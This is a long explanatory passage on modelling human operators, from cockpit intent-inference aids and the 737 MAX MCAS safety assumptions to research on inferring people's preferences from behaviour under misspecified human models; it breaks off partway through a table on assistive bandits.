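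The modellers had the learning data while developing their models, and Gluck and Pew expected the models to fit it fairly well. Participants then judged aircraft with values they had never seen, without feedback, and the modellers had to predict their answers without any data from this stage. Campbell and Bolton, who helped supervise part of the data collection, see the contrast between the models' fit to the learning data and their predictions of the new judgments as a sign of how difficult such prediction is. Similarly, if a code reviewer has learned from small patches, a model calibrated on those patches may predict badly how the reviewer will judge the first very large one.

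### Why a model of the average may describe nobody

NASA's eye-tracking data show how much three experienced pilots can differ. The table gives the share of time each pilot spent looking at the synthetic vision display on a routine approach in poor visibility, and the share that the D-OMAR team's model predicted.

| Part of the approach | Pilot 3 | Pilot 4 | Pilot 5 | Average of the three | Model |
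|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from 10,000 to 1,800 feet | 24% | 15% | 12% | 17% | 26% |
| Final approach, 1,800 to 650 feet | 19% | 34% | 49% | 34% | 28% |

The model's prediction of 28% for the final approach was off by 9, 5 and 21 percentage points for the three pilots. Its prediction hardly changed between the two segments, perhaps because its designers assumed that pilots alternate between the new display and the old ones. The pilots' order also reversed, with Pilot 3 using the new display most during the descent and least on the final approach. A single number for how much each pilot likes the display would not describe these differences. With so few flights, though, we can't tell a pilot's stable habits from what that pilot happened to do that day.

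The average of the three was close to Pilot 4 both times, but an average may not be close to any individual. The ACT-R model that learned where to look shows how this could happen. When the new display and the old ones showed the same information, the simulated pilot at first chose between them at random. Looking again at the same display took less effort than moving to another, so whichever display the pilot happened to use more became more attractive, until the pilot took all such information from one source. If half of all pilots settled on each source, they would on average use the new display half the time, although each pilot would use either the new display or the old ones every time. A designer who used that average would underestimate how badly the pilots who relied on the new display would cope if it failed.

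Averages can also misrepresent how individuals change. Suppose ten people guess at yes-or-no questions until they suddenly discover the rule, with one person discovering it in each of ten sessions. Their average error rate falls steadily from 50% to zero, so a model of gradual learning would fit the average but be wrong about all ten people.

In control tasks, a design that is stable for the average operator can be unstable for a slower one. At a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, oscillations grow once the pilot's delay passes about 0.39 seconds. If two pilots have delays of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, a design tested at their average of 0.3 seconds looks stable, but the slower pilot would lose control.

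An obvious remedy is to fit the model to each person. Rehling and colleagues proposed doing this with simple tests instead of the behavior they wanted to predict. They used the tests to estimate two ACT-R parameters for each person, one for working memory capacity and one for the speed and skill of physical responses. They then put those values into an existing model of the AMBR task and compared the model's performance with the person's. They reported encouraging but preliminary results, and cautioned that the method would need particular care in tasks where people adopt very different strategies. NASA's pilots may have done so, and two pilots with the same memory and reflexes could still disagree about which display to trust.

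In *If God Handed Us the Ground-Truth Theory of Memory*, Popov makes this kind of test the standard for a complete theory. Such a theory would predict what each individual does in any new memory task, either with no refitting or with parameters estimated only from a separate, standardized set of tests. Popov thinks that existing models, including his own, fall well short, and that fitting parameters often makes them little more than proofs of concept. This standard is very high for an engineer who needs to model one cockpit, but a system that encounters new users in new situations needs a model that comes close to it, at least for the behavior the system relies on.

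*Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations* (Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, shows that fitting a model's parameters to each person can correct some of its errors but not others. The study used recordings of ten people following a moving target with a control stick. Partway through, the stick switched from setting speed to setting acceleration, which is harder to control, or the reverse.

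Hess's model represents the operator with two gains, which set how strongly the operator responds to being in the wrong place and to moving at the wrong rate. The model continually compares the rate the operator is aiming for with the rate the machine delivers. When the mismatch reaches three times its usual size, the model adjusts the gains in proportion to the mismatch until control is stable again. Hess's original version prevented any adjustment before the machine changed, which gave the simulated pilot information that a real one lacks. Jakimovska and colleagues removed this restriction and added a reaction delay.

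With gains fitted to each person, the model accurately described all ten people's steady tracking. When the task became harder, it could also reproduce how people adjusted, but the researchers could trigger the adjustment only for those whose crossover frequency before the change was above 0.9 radians per second. When the task became easier, the model missed the change in people's behavior. Their tracking did not get noticeably worse, so the mismatch never grew large enough to trigger an adjustment.

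Fitting the model's gains to each person cannot fix this, because the model would still assume that people adapt only when things go wrong. An overseer model built on the same assumption would not predict an overseer gradually ceasing to check an AI system's work because it has been reliable for months.

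## Machines that acted on assumptions about their operators

Engineers use most operator models to test a design before anyone relies on it. From the 1980s, they also built systems that inferred what the operator was trying to do and adapted to it. These systems use a run-time human model, which they update as the person acts. A design-time human model, by contrast, is an assumption about people that engineers settle before a machine enters service and that the machine never checks. The Boeing 737 MAX relied on a design-time model.

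### Matching actions to goals, plans and tasks

In the 1980s, Christine Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech built OFMspert (Operator Function Model Expert System), an assistant for people running a simulated NASA satellite control center. The operators checked that data was arriving, replaced failed equipment and found equipment for unscheduled satellite contacts. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes the system's central component, an explicit model of the operator. The designers wrote down the operator's goals, the plans for each goal, the tasks in each plan, and the commands or display requests that can support each task. They also listed the events that start or end each goal.

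Intent inference then works from both ends. Events in the control center tell the program which goals, plans and tasks to expect, and the program tries to link each thing the operator does to one or more of those tasks. Mitchell's *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (1989) includes a worked example by Jones, Mitchell and Rubin:

1. Contact with a satellite begins. OFMspert posts the goal of controlling that mission, with plans to monitor its data and its hardware. When contact with a second satellite begins, it posts the same structure again.
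2. The operator opens the main telemetry page, which shows incoming data. OFMspert links this action to the task of checking data for both satellites.
3. A processor fails, and OFMspert posts a plan to replace it. One task in the plan is to find out how long the replacement will be needed.
4. The operator opens the telemetry page again. The page can also help with that new task, so OFMspert now links the same action to three tasks.
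5. The operator opens the schedule of a different kind of component. No current task calls for it, and OFMspert cannot interpret the action.

Jones and colleagues describe the rule in step 4 as giving the operator "the benefit of the doubt". It makes unfair criticism less likely, but an operator who opened the page for one reason gets credit for three tasks, so they may not get a reminder about a task they have forgotten.

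Mitchell's group tested these inferences in two experiments. In the first, an expert studied 30 hours of logs from ten operators and judged the purpose of each action. In the second, two other operators explained their actions aloud over seven sessions. The slides *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control* give the share of actions for which OFMspert's inferences matched the expert's judgments and the share for which they matched the operators' explanations. The table shows six of the thirteen types of action.

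| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with operators' own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Configure equipment for a satellite | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a failed component | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Reconfigure after a scheduling failure | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Open the main telemetry page | 96.3% | 70.2% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
| Open the page of pending requests | 16.7% | 33.3% |

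The program was generally better at explaining commands than at explaining why people looked things up. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to the fact that the model did not represent planning or browsing, such as when an operator checked a schedule to prepare for a later contact.

The row for equipment schedules also shows how much a validation result can depend on who supplies the right answer. The two experiments used different operators, so we can't tell whether the expert misread the logs or the ten operators used schedules differently. Either way, an overall verdict that OFMspert "compared favorably" with human interpretations doesn't show where an assistant would most often misunderstand its operator.

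### What the aid changes in the cockpit

Military aviation took the same idea much further. In the mid-1980s, the US Air Force and the defense research agency DARPA started the Pilot's Associate program to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reports that Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to develop a version, and that both had demonstrated a full simulated mission by 1991. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a set of cooperating programs. Two assessed the situation and the aircraft's condition, two made plans, and one managed the interface with the pilot. The system inferred the pilot's intent mainly from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities.

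The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a research program of about $80 million, applied the approach to attack and scout helicopters with two crew members. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes a network of tasks that represented the mission plan and its alternatives. A program called the Crew Intent Estimator compared the crew's actions with this network and revised the list of active tasks when the crew seemed to be doing something else.

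Suppose someone on the ground fires a rifle at the helicopter. Its sensors cannot detect small-arms fire, but the pilot swerves, turns a weapon toward the source and makes a radio call. The estimator matches this pattern to a stored template and infers that the crew is performing "actions on contact", the Army's term for the response to meeting an enemy. The cockpit displays then change to suit that task, with the map zooming in on the threat and symbols for enemy positions replacing navigation symbols. If the crew then attacks, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. The system also moves pop-up windows so that they don't cover important symbols.

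These changes are unhelpful if the crew only means to fly past the threat, because the route it needs is no longer on the map. Such mistakes can be common even if the estimator is fairly accurate. Suppose crews respond to one encounter in five and fly past the other four. An estimator that detects 90% of responses and wrongly reports one in 10% of the other encounters will produce 18 correct reports and 8 false ones per 100 encounters, so nearly a third of its reports will be false. A stricter template would reduce the false reports but miss more of the real responses, when the crew most needs help.

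### How pilots rated it

Miller and Hannen report simulator tests from early 1998 in which four crews (eight pilots) flew realistic missions with and without the associate. Both versions of the cockpit had the same advanced sensors and conventional automation. The designers had implemented intent estimation only for actions on contact, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the system would distinguish among many plans.

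On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the pilots gave an average of 4.15 for how often the system recognized actions on contact when it should. They gave 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it did so when they instead meant to continue past a threat. They gave a similar rating for how often they had to override or correct its display changes. Even so, their perceived workload fell from 57 to 46 points on a standard questionnaire, a statistically significant difference. The pilots could have switched off any of the display behaviors, but all eight left them all on.

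These results are good evidence that the pilots found the associate useful, but weaker evidence that intent inference was the reason. The associate also planned routes, assessed threats and combined sensor data, any of which could have reduced workload. The pilots' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the two versions, and such ratings can't reveal mistakes the pilots didn't notice. Miller and Hannen, who worked for two of the companies developing the system, had not yet finished analyzing the objective performance data.

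### Showing the inference and letting the crew correct it

The designers' main remedy for wrong inferences was a set of four small illuminated buttons on each pilot's panel. The buttons displayed, in words, what the system took to be the current phase of the mission, the pilot's main task, the copilot's main task and its own main task. A pilot who saw a wrong entry could press the button and choose another. Funk and Miller, in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, report that pilots rated this display 4.25 out of 5 for usefulness. They suggest the display may help explain why pilots accepted a system that sometimes misread them, though nobody tested the system without it.

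Funk and Miller go further and argue that even perfect intent inference might not be good enough. They imagine a driver who mentions needing milk, after which the car's navigation system tells the driver to turn right. The driver cannot tell whether the turn leads to a shop or to the original destination, and so has reason to doubt the instruction even if it is correct. Funk and Miller concede that the Pilot's Associate program had, to some extent, made the mistake of giving its system too much autonomy.

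Funk and Miller explain that pilots have less work when an adaptive system configures everything for them than when they do it themselves, but they cannot always predict what the system will do. Funk and Miller think it is probably impossible to both reduce workload and keep perfect predictability in a system that has to adapt to complex situations.

The designers therefore tried to limit when and how the system intervened. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate scored each possible cockpit layout and subtracted points for putting information where the pilot would not expect it. It chose such a layout only if the benefit outweighed the penalty. Funk and Miller later proposed developing such penalties into "etiquette rules" for automation. Miller and Dorneich recommend that pilots be able to authorize changes in advance, get notice of them and quickly restore the previous display. Some later helicopter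 assistants first draw the crew's attention to a neglected task, then simplify the work if the crew is overloaded, and take over a task only as a last resort.

Mitchell's group had limited the machine's control more strictly. Ally, a version of OFMspert that could operate the equipment, monitored the satellites on its own but issued commands only when the operator delegated a task. If it found a spare for a failed processor, it offered to make the replacement and waited for an answer. The operator could interrupt it at any time or delete a fault it had diagnosed wrongly. A wrong inference therefore usually led only to an unwanted offer. In Mitchell's experiment, one person working with Ally controlled the system about as well as two people working together.

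### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It responded to sensor readings, the position of the flaps and the pilots' use of certain switches. The software did not model pilots, but Boeing's engineers had to do so in their safety assessment, by assuming what pilots would do if MCAS activated by mistake.

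Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assessment of the system in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the report, the original MCAS could activate when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors reported too high an angle. It then moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. A sensor stuck on a false high reading could make it do this repeatedly.

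Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment relied on four assumptions, which it used for all its aircraft and based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the controls and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
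- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy forces on the controls.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

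Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That classification set the safety requirements for the parts that supported MCAS. A mistaken assumption about pilots could therefore lead Boeing to accept a weaker safeguard, making the aircraft itself less safe.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings it would produce. Boeing therefore relied on a test of how pilots respond to one clear problem to judge how they would respond to several alarms at once.

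### What the crews faced

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew corrected it. They briefly extended the flaps, and after they retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died.

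A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They also countered several activations before they noticed the pattern. The captain then disconnected the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false sensor reading, with instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than its right. The captain only partly corrected the first MCAS activation. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down,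 so they had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two short electric adjustments to the stabilizer, which suggests that the crew had turned its motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing's assumption had some basis, since the Lion Air crew that landed safely showed that pilots could recognize the problem and stop it. The assumption failed because the design needed crews to do this promptly and reliably. Three crews faced the same kind of failure and each responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumption.

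### What the Safety Board recommended

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also concluded that manufacturers needed a standard way to test such assumptions, and that pilots needed clearer information about what to do first. The problem was not new. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry which had already found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. Its seven recommendations asked the FAA to:

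1. require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed;
2. require the same for all other large passenger and cargo aircraft types certified in the US;
3. notify regulators in other countries and encourage them to check their own processes;
4. develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures;
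5. write those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows;
6. develop design standards for tools that help pilots identify the most important problem;
7. require such tools on large aircraft.

In November 2020, the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again with a redesigned MCAS and new simulator training for pilots. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once for each episode of high readings, and cannot push the nose down so far that pilots are unable to hold it up with the column. These changes make the aircraft less dependent on assumptions about how pilots respond, because a crew that takes ten seconds to understand what is happening now has a much better chance of recovering. In December 2020, Congress passed a law ordering an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots' responses,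 including how quickly they respond.

The helicopter's associate and MCAS both acted on a mistaken idea of what a pilot was doing or would do. A helicopter crew could read the associate's inference on the panel and correct it with a button, and the mistake had usually changed only a display. The 737 MAX crews could feel the column and see the trim wheel turn, but no instrument showed them that a single faulty sensor was causing the alarms, or that to keep the aircraft safe they had to ignore the other alarms and go straight to the cutout switches. MCAS could also move the stabilizer again each time they corrected it.

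## Inferring what people want from a wrong model of their behaviour

Suppose a code reviewer repeatedly chooses between a quick patch, which corrects the shop's invoices today, and a thorough fix, which takes a week but also prevents later failures. On reflection, the reviewer values the patch at 1 and the fix at 3. When choosing, though, the reviewer is short-sighted and discounts anything that arrives next week to 0.2 of its value, so the fix feels worth 0.6. If the reviewer is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, they pick the patch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.4)), or 88%.

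An assistant watching these choices knows that β is 5 and that the quick patch is worth 1, but it assumes that the reviewer weighs today and next week equally. Under that assumption, the expected share of quick patches is 88% only if the thorough fix is worth 0.6, so the assistant infers 0.6. More data makes it more confident in this estimate, even though the true value is 3. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.72 after 100 choices, and from about 0.59 to 0.61 after 10,000.

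If the assistant then chooses for the reviewer, it picks the quick patch every time, which is worth 1. The reviewer alone averaged 1.24, because they chose the thorough fix 12% of the time. The reviewer is therefore worse off with the assistant's help than without it, although the assistant predicts their choices perfectly. Testing its predictions on held-out choices of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

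An assistant that knew the weight was 0.2 would divide 0.6 by it and recover 3. One that assumed a weight of 0.5 would infer 1.2, which is wrong but still leads to the thorough fix. A rough correction is enough in this example, but it may not be in others.

### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a slightly wrong human model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person. To calculate this, take the ratio of each choice's actual probability to the probability the model gave it, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the person's choices. The divergence is zero if the model matches the person exactly. In the patch example, a reviewer with the same values but no short-sightedness would pick the quick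 patch about once in 22,000 choices, so the divergence is large, about 8.4.

Hong and colleagues prove a negative result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of observed choices and any limit on the model's error, however small, they can construct a hypothetical person for whom the model stays within that limit, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

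Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1 and wants either low or high numbers. Suppose someone who wants low numbers is a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to pick a number in one extremely narrow band at the top. If the band is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes the person's overall behaviour, so the divergence is tiny. But a system that observes only a choice from that band will conclude that the person wants high numbers. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist. The example requires the quirk to fall on exactly the actions that the system observed, and very similar actions to be improbable.

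Their good news is a bound that holds under an extra condition:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward changes.

The system picks the reward under which the observed choices are most probable. On average, the true reward gives each choice a log-probability at most D lower than this best-fitting reward does. The extra condition, strong log-concavity, implies that a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one gives an average log-probability at least (c/2)d² lower. For the true reward, (c/2)d² therefore cannot exceed D, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

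Roughly, the condition rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward grows and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example that violates it. On a small grid, moving up is the best action if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who sees a person move up can't tell whether the reward is low or high.

Even when the condition holds, the bound is weak if c is small. In the patch example, if the thorough fix could be worth anything from 0.6 to 3, c is about 0.001. It is this small because a clear-sighted reviewer would almost never pick the quick patch when the thorough fix is worth 3, and would behave nearly the same if it were worth 2.9. The bound on the squared error is then about 15,000, while the actual squared error is 5.76.

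Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that short-sightedness can cause. They describe it with a discount factor γ, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t. If the person uses γ₁ and the system assumes γ₂, then

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The bound shrinks as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very large. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it is 200. A similar bound holds for people who are wrong about what their actions will cause.

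Their experiments were more reassuring than these numbers. On grids, simulated people could walk to a distant goal past lava traps or settle for a smaller reward nearby, with a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. They either underestimated this risk or were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the model of their behaviour were accompanied by small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

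Ten people played a version of the video game Lunar Lander, and the system had to infer from their steering where the landing pad was. The researchers trained one network to imitate all ten players' recorded flights and treated it as the correct model of human behaviour. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system's estimate improved as the researchers gradually replaced its assumption of near-perfect flying with the imitation network, and a small remaining error never led to a terrible estimate.

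This is evidence that reward inference can degrade gracefully, but it covers an easy case. The system had to infer a single number, and the "true human" was a blend of ten people who may have flown differently. The researchers also improved the system's model by mixing in the true human model, whereas someone improving a model in practice doesn't know which changes bring it closer to the person. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

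### Which errors each model tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring rewards from a sequence of actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors the field's standard models of human behaviour can tolerate. They assumed unlimited data and asked when the inferred reward is certain to meet each of two requirements. The weaker is that it has the same best policies as the true reward, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The stronger is that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

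| Human model | What it assumes | People for whom the best policies still come out right | People for whom the whole ranking still comes out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The person always takes a best action | Only people who fit the model exactly | None, even if they fit the model |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes better actions more often | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
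| Maximal causal entropy | The person trades reward against keeping their actions varied | A group with no simple description | People who make the same trade-off with any weight on variety |

The optimality model assumes that every action a person takes is one of the best available, so a single slip can change the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model allows for slips, and a wrong β rescales all the inferred values without changing their ranking.

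The table also shows what went wrong with the patches. The short-sighted reviewer takes the worse option most of the time, so the Boltzmann model does not prevent the error. If the reviewer had given next week's reward a weight of 0.5, the thorough fix would have felt worth 1.5 and they would have chosen it 92% of the time. The assistant would have inferred a value of 1.5 instead of 3 but still made the right choice.

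None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions cause. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a person used. However, their test in that paper counted any difference in the best policies as a failure, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies.

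*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if the rankings are essentially unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

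The mechanism resembles a loan. Suppose a person can either take 5 now, or receive 900 now and pay back 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the loan is worth 900 − 900 = 0, so the person does better to take the 5. With a factor of 0.89, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = 10, so the person borrows. A system that observes this choice and assumes a factor of 0.90 will infer that the person values the loan at more than 5. If 0.90 is the weight the person would endorse and 0.89 reflects a slight bias, the system has ranked the two options in the wrong order. With a larger loan, an even smaller error in the discount factor can reverse the ranking.

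The system can make the same mistake if it is wrong about a person's beliefs. Suppose someone accepts a bet in which they win or lose 1,000. The bet's expected value is 20 if they think their chance of winning is 51%, but zero if they think it is 50%. A system that wrongly assumes they think it is 50% will misread why they accepted.

Skalse and Abate also showed that inferences from models like Boltzmann rationality, in which choices change smoothly with rewards, are sensitive to tiny changes in behaviour. Someone who very slightly prefers option A behaves almost the same as someone who very slightly prefers option B, so a slight habit of clicking the left-hand button can reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out small rewards does not solve this, because a large reward may consist mostly of amounts that do not affect the choice, such as an equal bonus for every option.

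### Why the two verdicts are compatible

Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both can be right because their guarantees cover different things.

Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity that the loan example depends on. If a system assumes a discount factor of 0.90, adding the loan's "900 now, 1,000 later" to the rewards doesn't change how the person should behave. The system therefore can't infer from behaviour whether those payments are part of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have this kind of ambiguity.

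The groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the numbers that define two rewards. Doubling every reward is a large error by that measure, although it changes no decision. Swapping two nearly equal rewards is a small error, although it reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate's distance depends only on the ranking.

Another difference is that Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds whatever the person wants, so a single problematic pair of rewards is enough to rule it out. They acknowledge that the guarantee might hold if the system could exclude such rewards in advance, but the designer would then have to be sure of not excluding the true one. Hong and colleagues' bound has a similar weakness, because it grows with the largest reward. For the loan, with two actions, a largest reward of 1,000 and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90, it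 allows a divergence of more than 3,600, so the bound is not useful in the case that Skalse and Abate worry about.

Which result matters more in practice probably depends on how many different rewards the system can represent. A system that only has to locate a landing pad can represent few strange combinations of rewards that cancel out. A large neural network trained to score any answer to any question can represent many more, so Skalse and Abate's warning seems more relevant to it. Their theorems do not show how often such a network would learn a bad reward, since that depends on which of the rewards that fit the data its training favours.

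The main reason to infer what people want, instead of copying what they do, is to act well in situations they have not demonstrated. The groups also agree that inference does not guarantee this. Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments magnify small differences between the inferred reward and the true one, and that they cannot bound the resulting loss without knowing the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee good results in an environment where actions have different effects, even if the model of the person is exactly right.

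### Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from biases

An obvious response is to have the system learn people's biases from data along with their wants. But the reviewer's 88% share of quick patches has several explanations that fit equally well:

- The thorough fix is worth 3 to the reviewer, who is short-sighted.
- The thorough fix is worth 0.6, and the reviewer weighs today and next week equally.
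- The thorough fix is worth 1.4, and the reviewer tends to choose the worse option (β = −5).
- The reviewer doesn't care either way and clicks the top button 88% of the time out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises their result as showing that if a system tries to learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from a single stream of behaviour, some useless explanations always remain, even if the system favours the simplest overall combination.

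Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because "chooses better options more often" and "chooses worse options more often" are equally short descriptions. A system can therefore take one explanation of a person's behaviour and reverse both everything the person wants and their competence, and the new explanation will predict the same behaviour and be almost exactly as simple.

Varying the choices can rule out some explanations. If the assistant offers both fixes for delivery on the same day and the reviewer now usually picks the thorough one, the second and fourth explanations no longer fit in their simple form. But this doesn't settle whether the reviewer's impatience is a mistake. Someone who cares more about correct invoices today than about failures next month would make the same choices as someone who will regret them, so a designer has to decide which to assume. Asking the reviewer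 is sensible, but the system then needs an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want.

Learning people's biases has also proved hard in practice. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Options the person never had

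Even a system that understands perfectly how a person chooses can misread a choice if it is wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

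Some errors of this kind are much worse than others because they reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a reviewer dislikes long patches but has to choose between one of 900 lines and one of 1,000, and approves the shorter one. If the assistant wrongly believes that the alternatives to the 900-line patch had 50 and 100 lines, it infers that the reviewer likes long patches, because the reviewer seems to have picked the longest one.

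Freedman and colleagues simulated this with routes across grids that contained lava. The simulated person wanted to avoid lava and finish quickly, and the robot inferred those wants from the best route on the person's list. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by having the wrong list. The losses were worst when the best route was only on the robot's list and the person also had routes that the robot did not know about. In that case, the average loss over 24 tests was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list instead contained all of the person's routes plus extra ones, including the best, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

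The difference arises because a longer list usually still contains something worse than what the person picked, which gives the robot some evidence of what the person was avoiding. In the patch example, an assistant that also listed the 1,000-line patch would see that the reviewer had rejected something even longer. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options. This makes a reversed inference less likely but does not prevent mistakes like the one about the peanuts.

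In most tests, the wrong list did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every category. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and the lists are as likely to be swapped as not. These conditions concern randomly generated lists, though, and people overlook options for systematic reasons.

In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The best available plan was to avoid both the lava and the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered that plan and rejected it, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about what they wanted.

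This error is easy to detect when the person picks something that is not on the system's list. The choice shows that the list is wrong, so the system can fall back on a cautious default.

### People who are still learning what they want

The models described so far also assume that people know what they want from the start. A new reviewer may approve quick patches for months before discovering how much trouble they cause. A system that makes this assumption will mistake the reviewer's inexperience for a settled preference for quick patches.

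*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a simple game. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, like slot machines, whose average payoffs a player learns by trying them. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round, but a robot decides which one to play. Only the person sees the payoff, so the robot has to learn about payoffs from the person's later suggestions.

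If the person already knows which option is best and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can simply choose whatever the person has suggested most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. But the same rule can fail permanently with a person who is still learning. Suppose the person knows that one option gives an average reward of 0.5, while a new one averages 0.7 but happens to give nothing at first. The person goes back to suggesting the familiar option, the robot takes those suggestions as evidence that the familiar option is better, and neither of them tries the new one again.

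The researchers then trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total payoff.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows what is best |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the best option so far, but a random one 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
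| Repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
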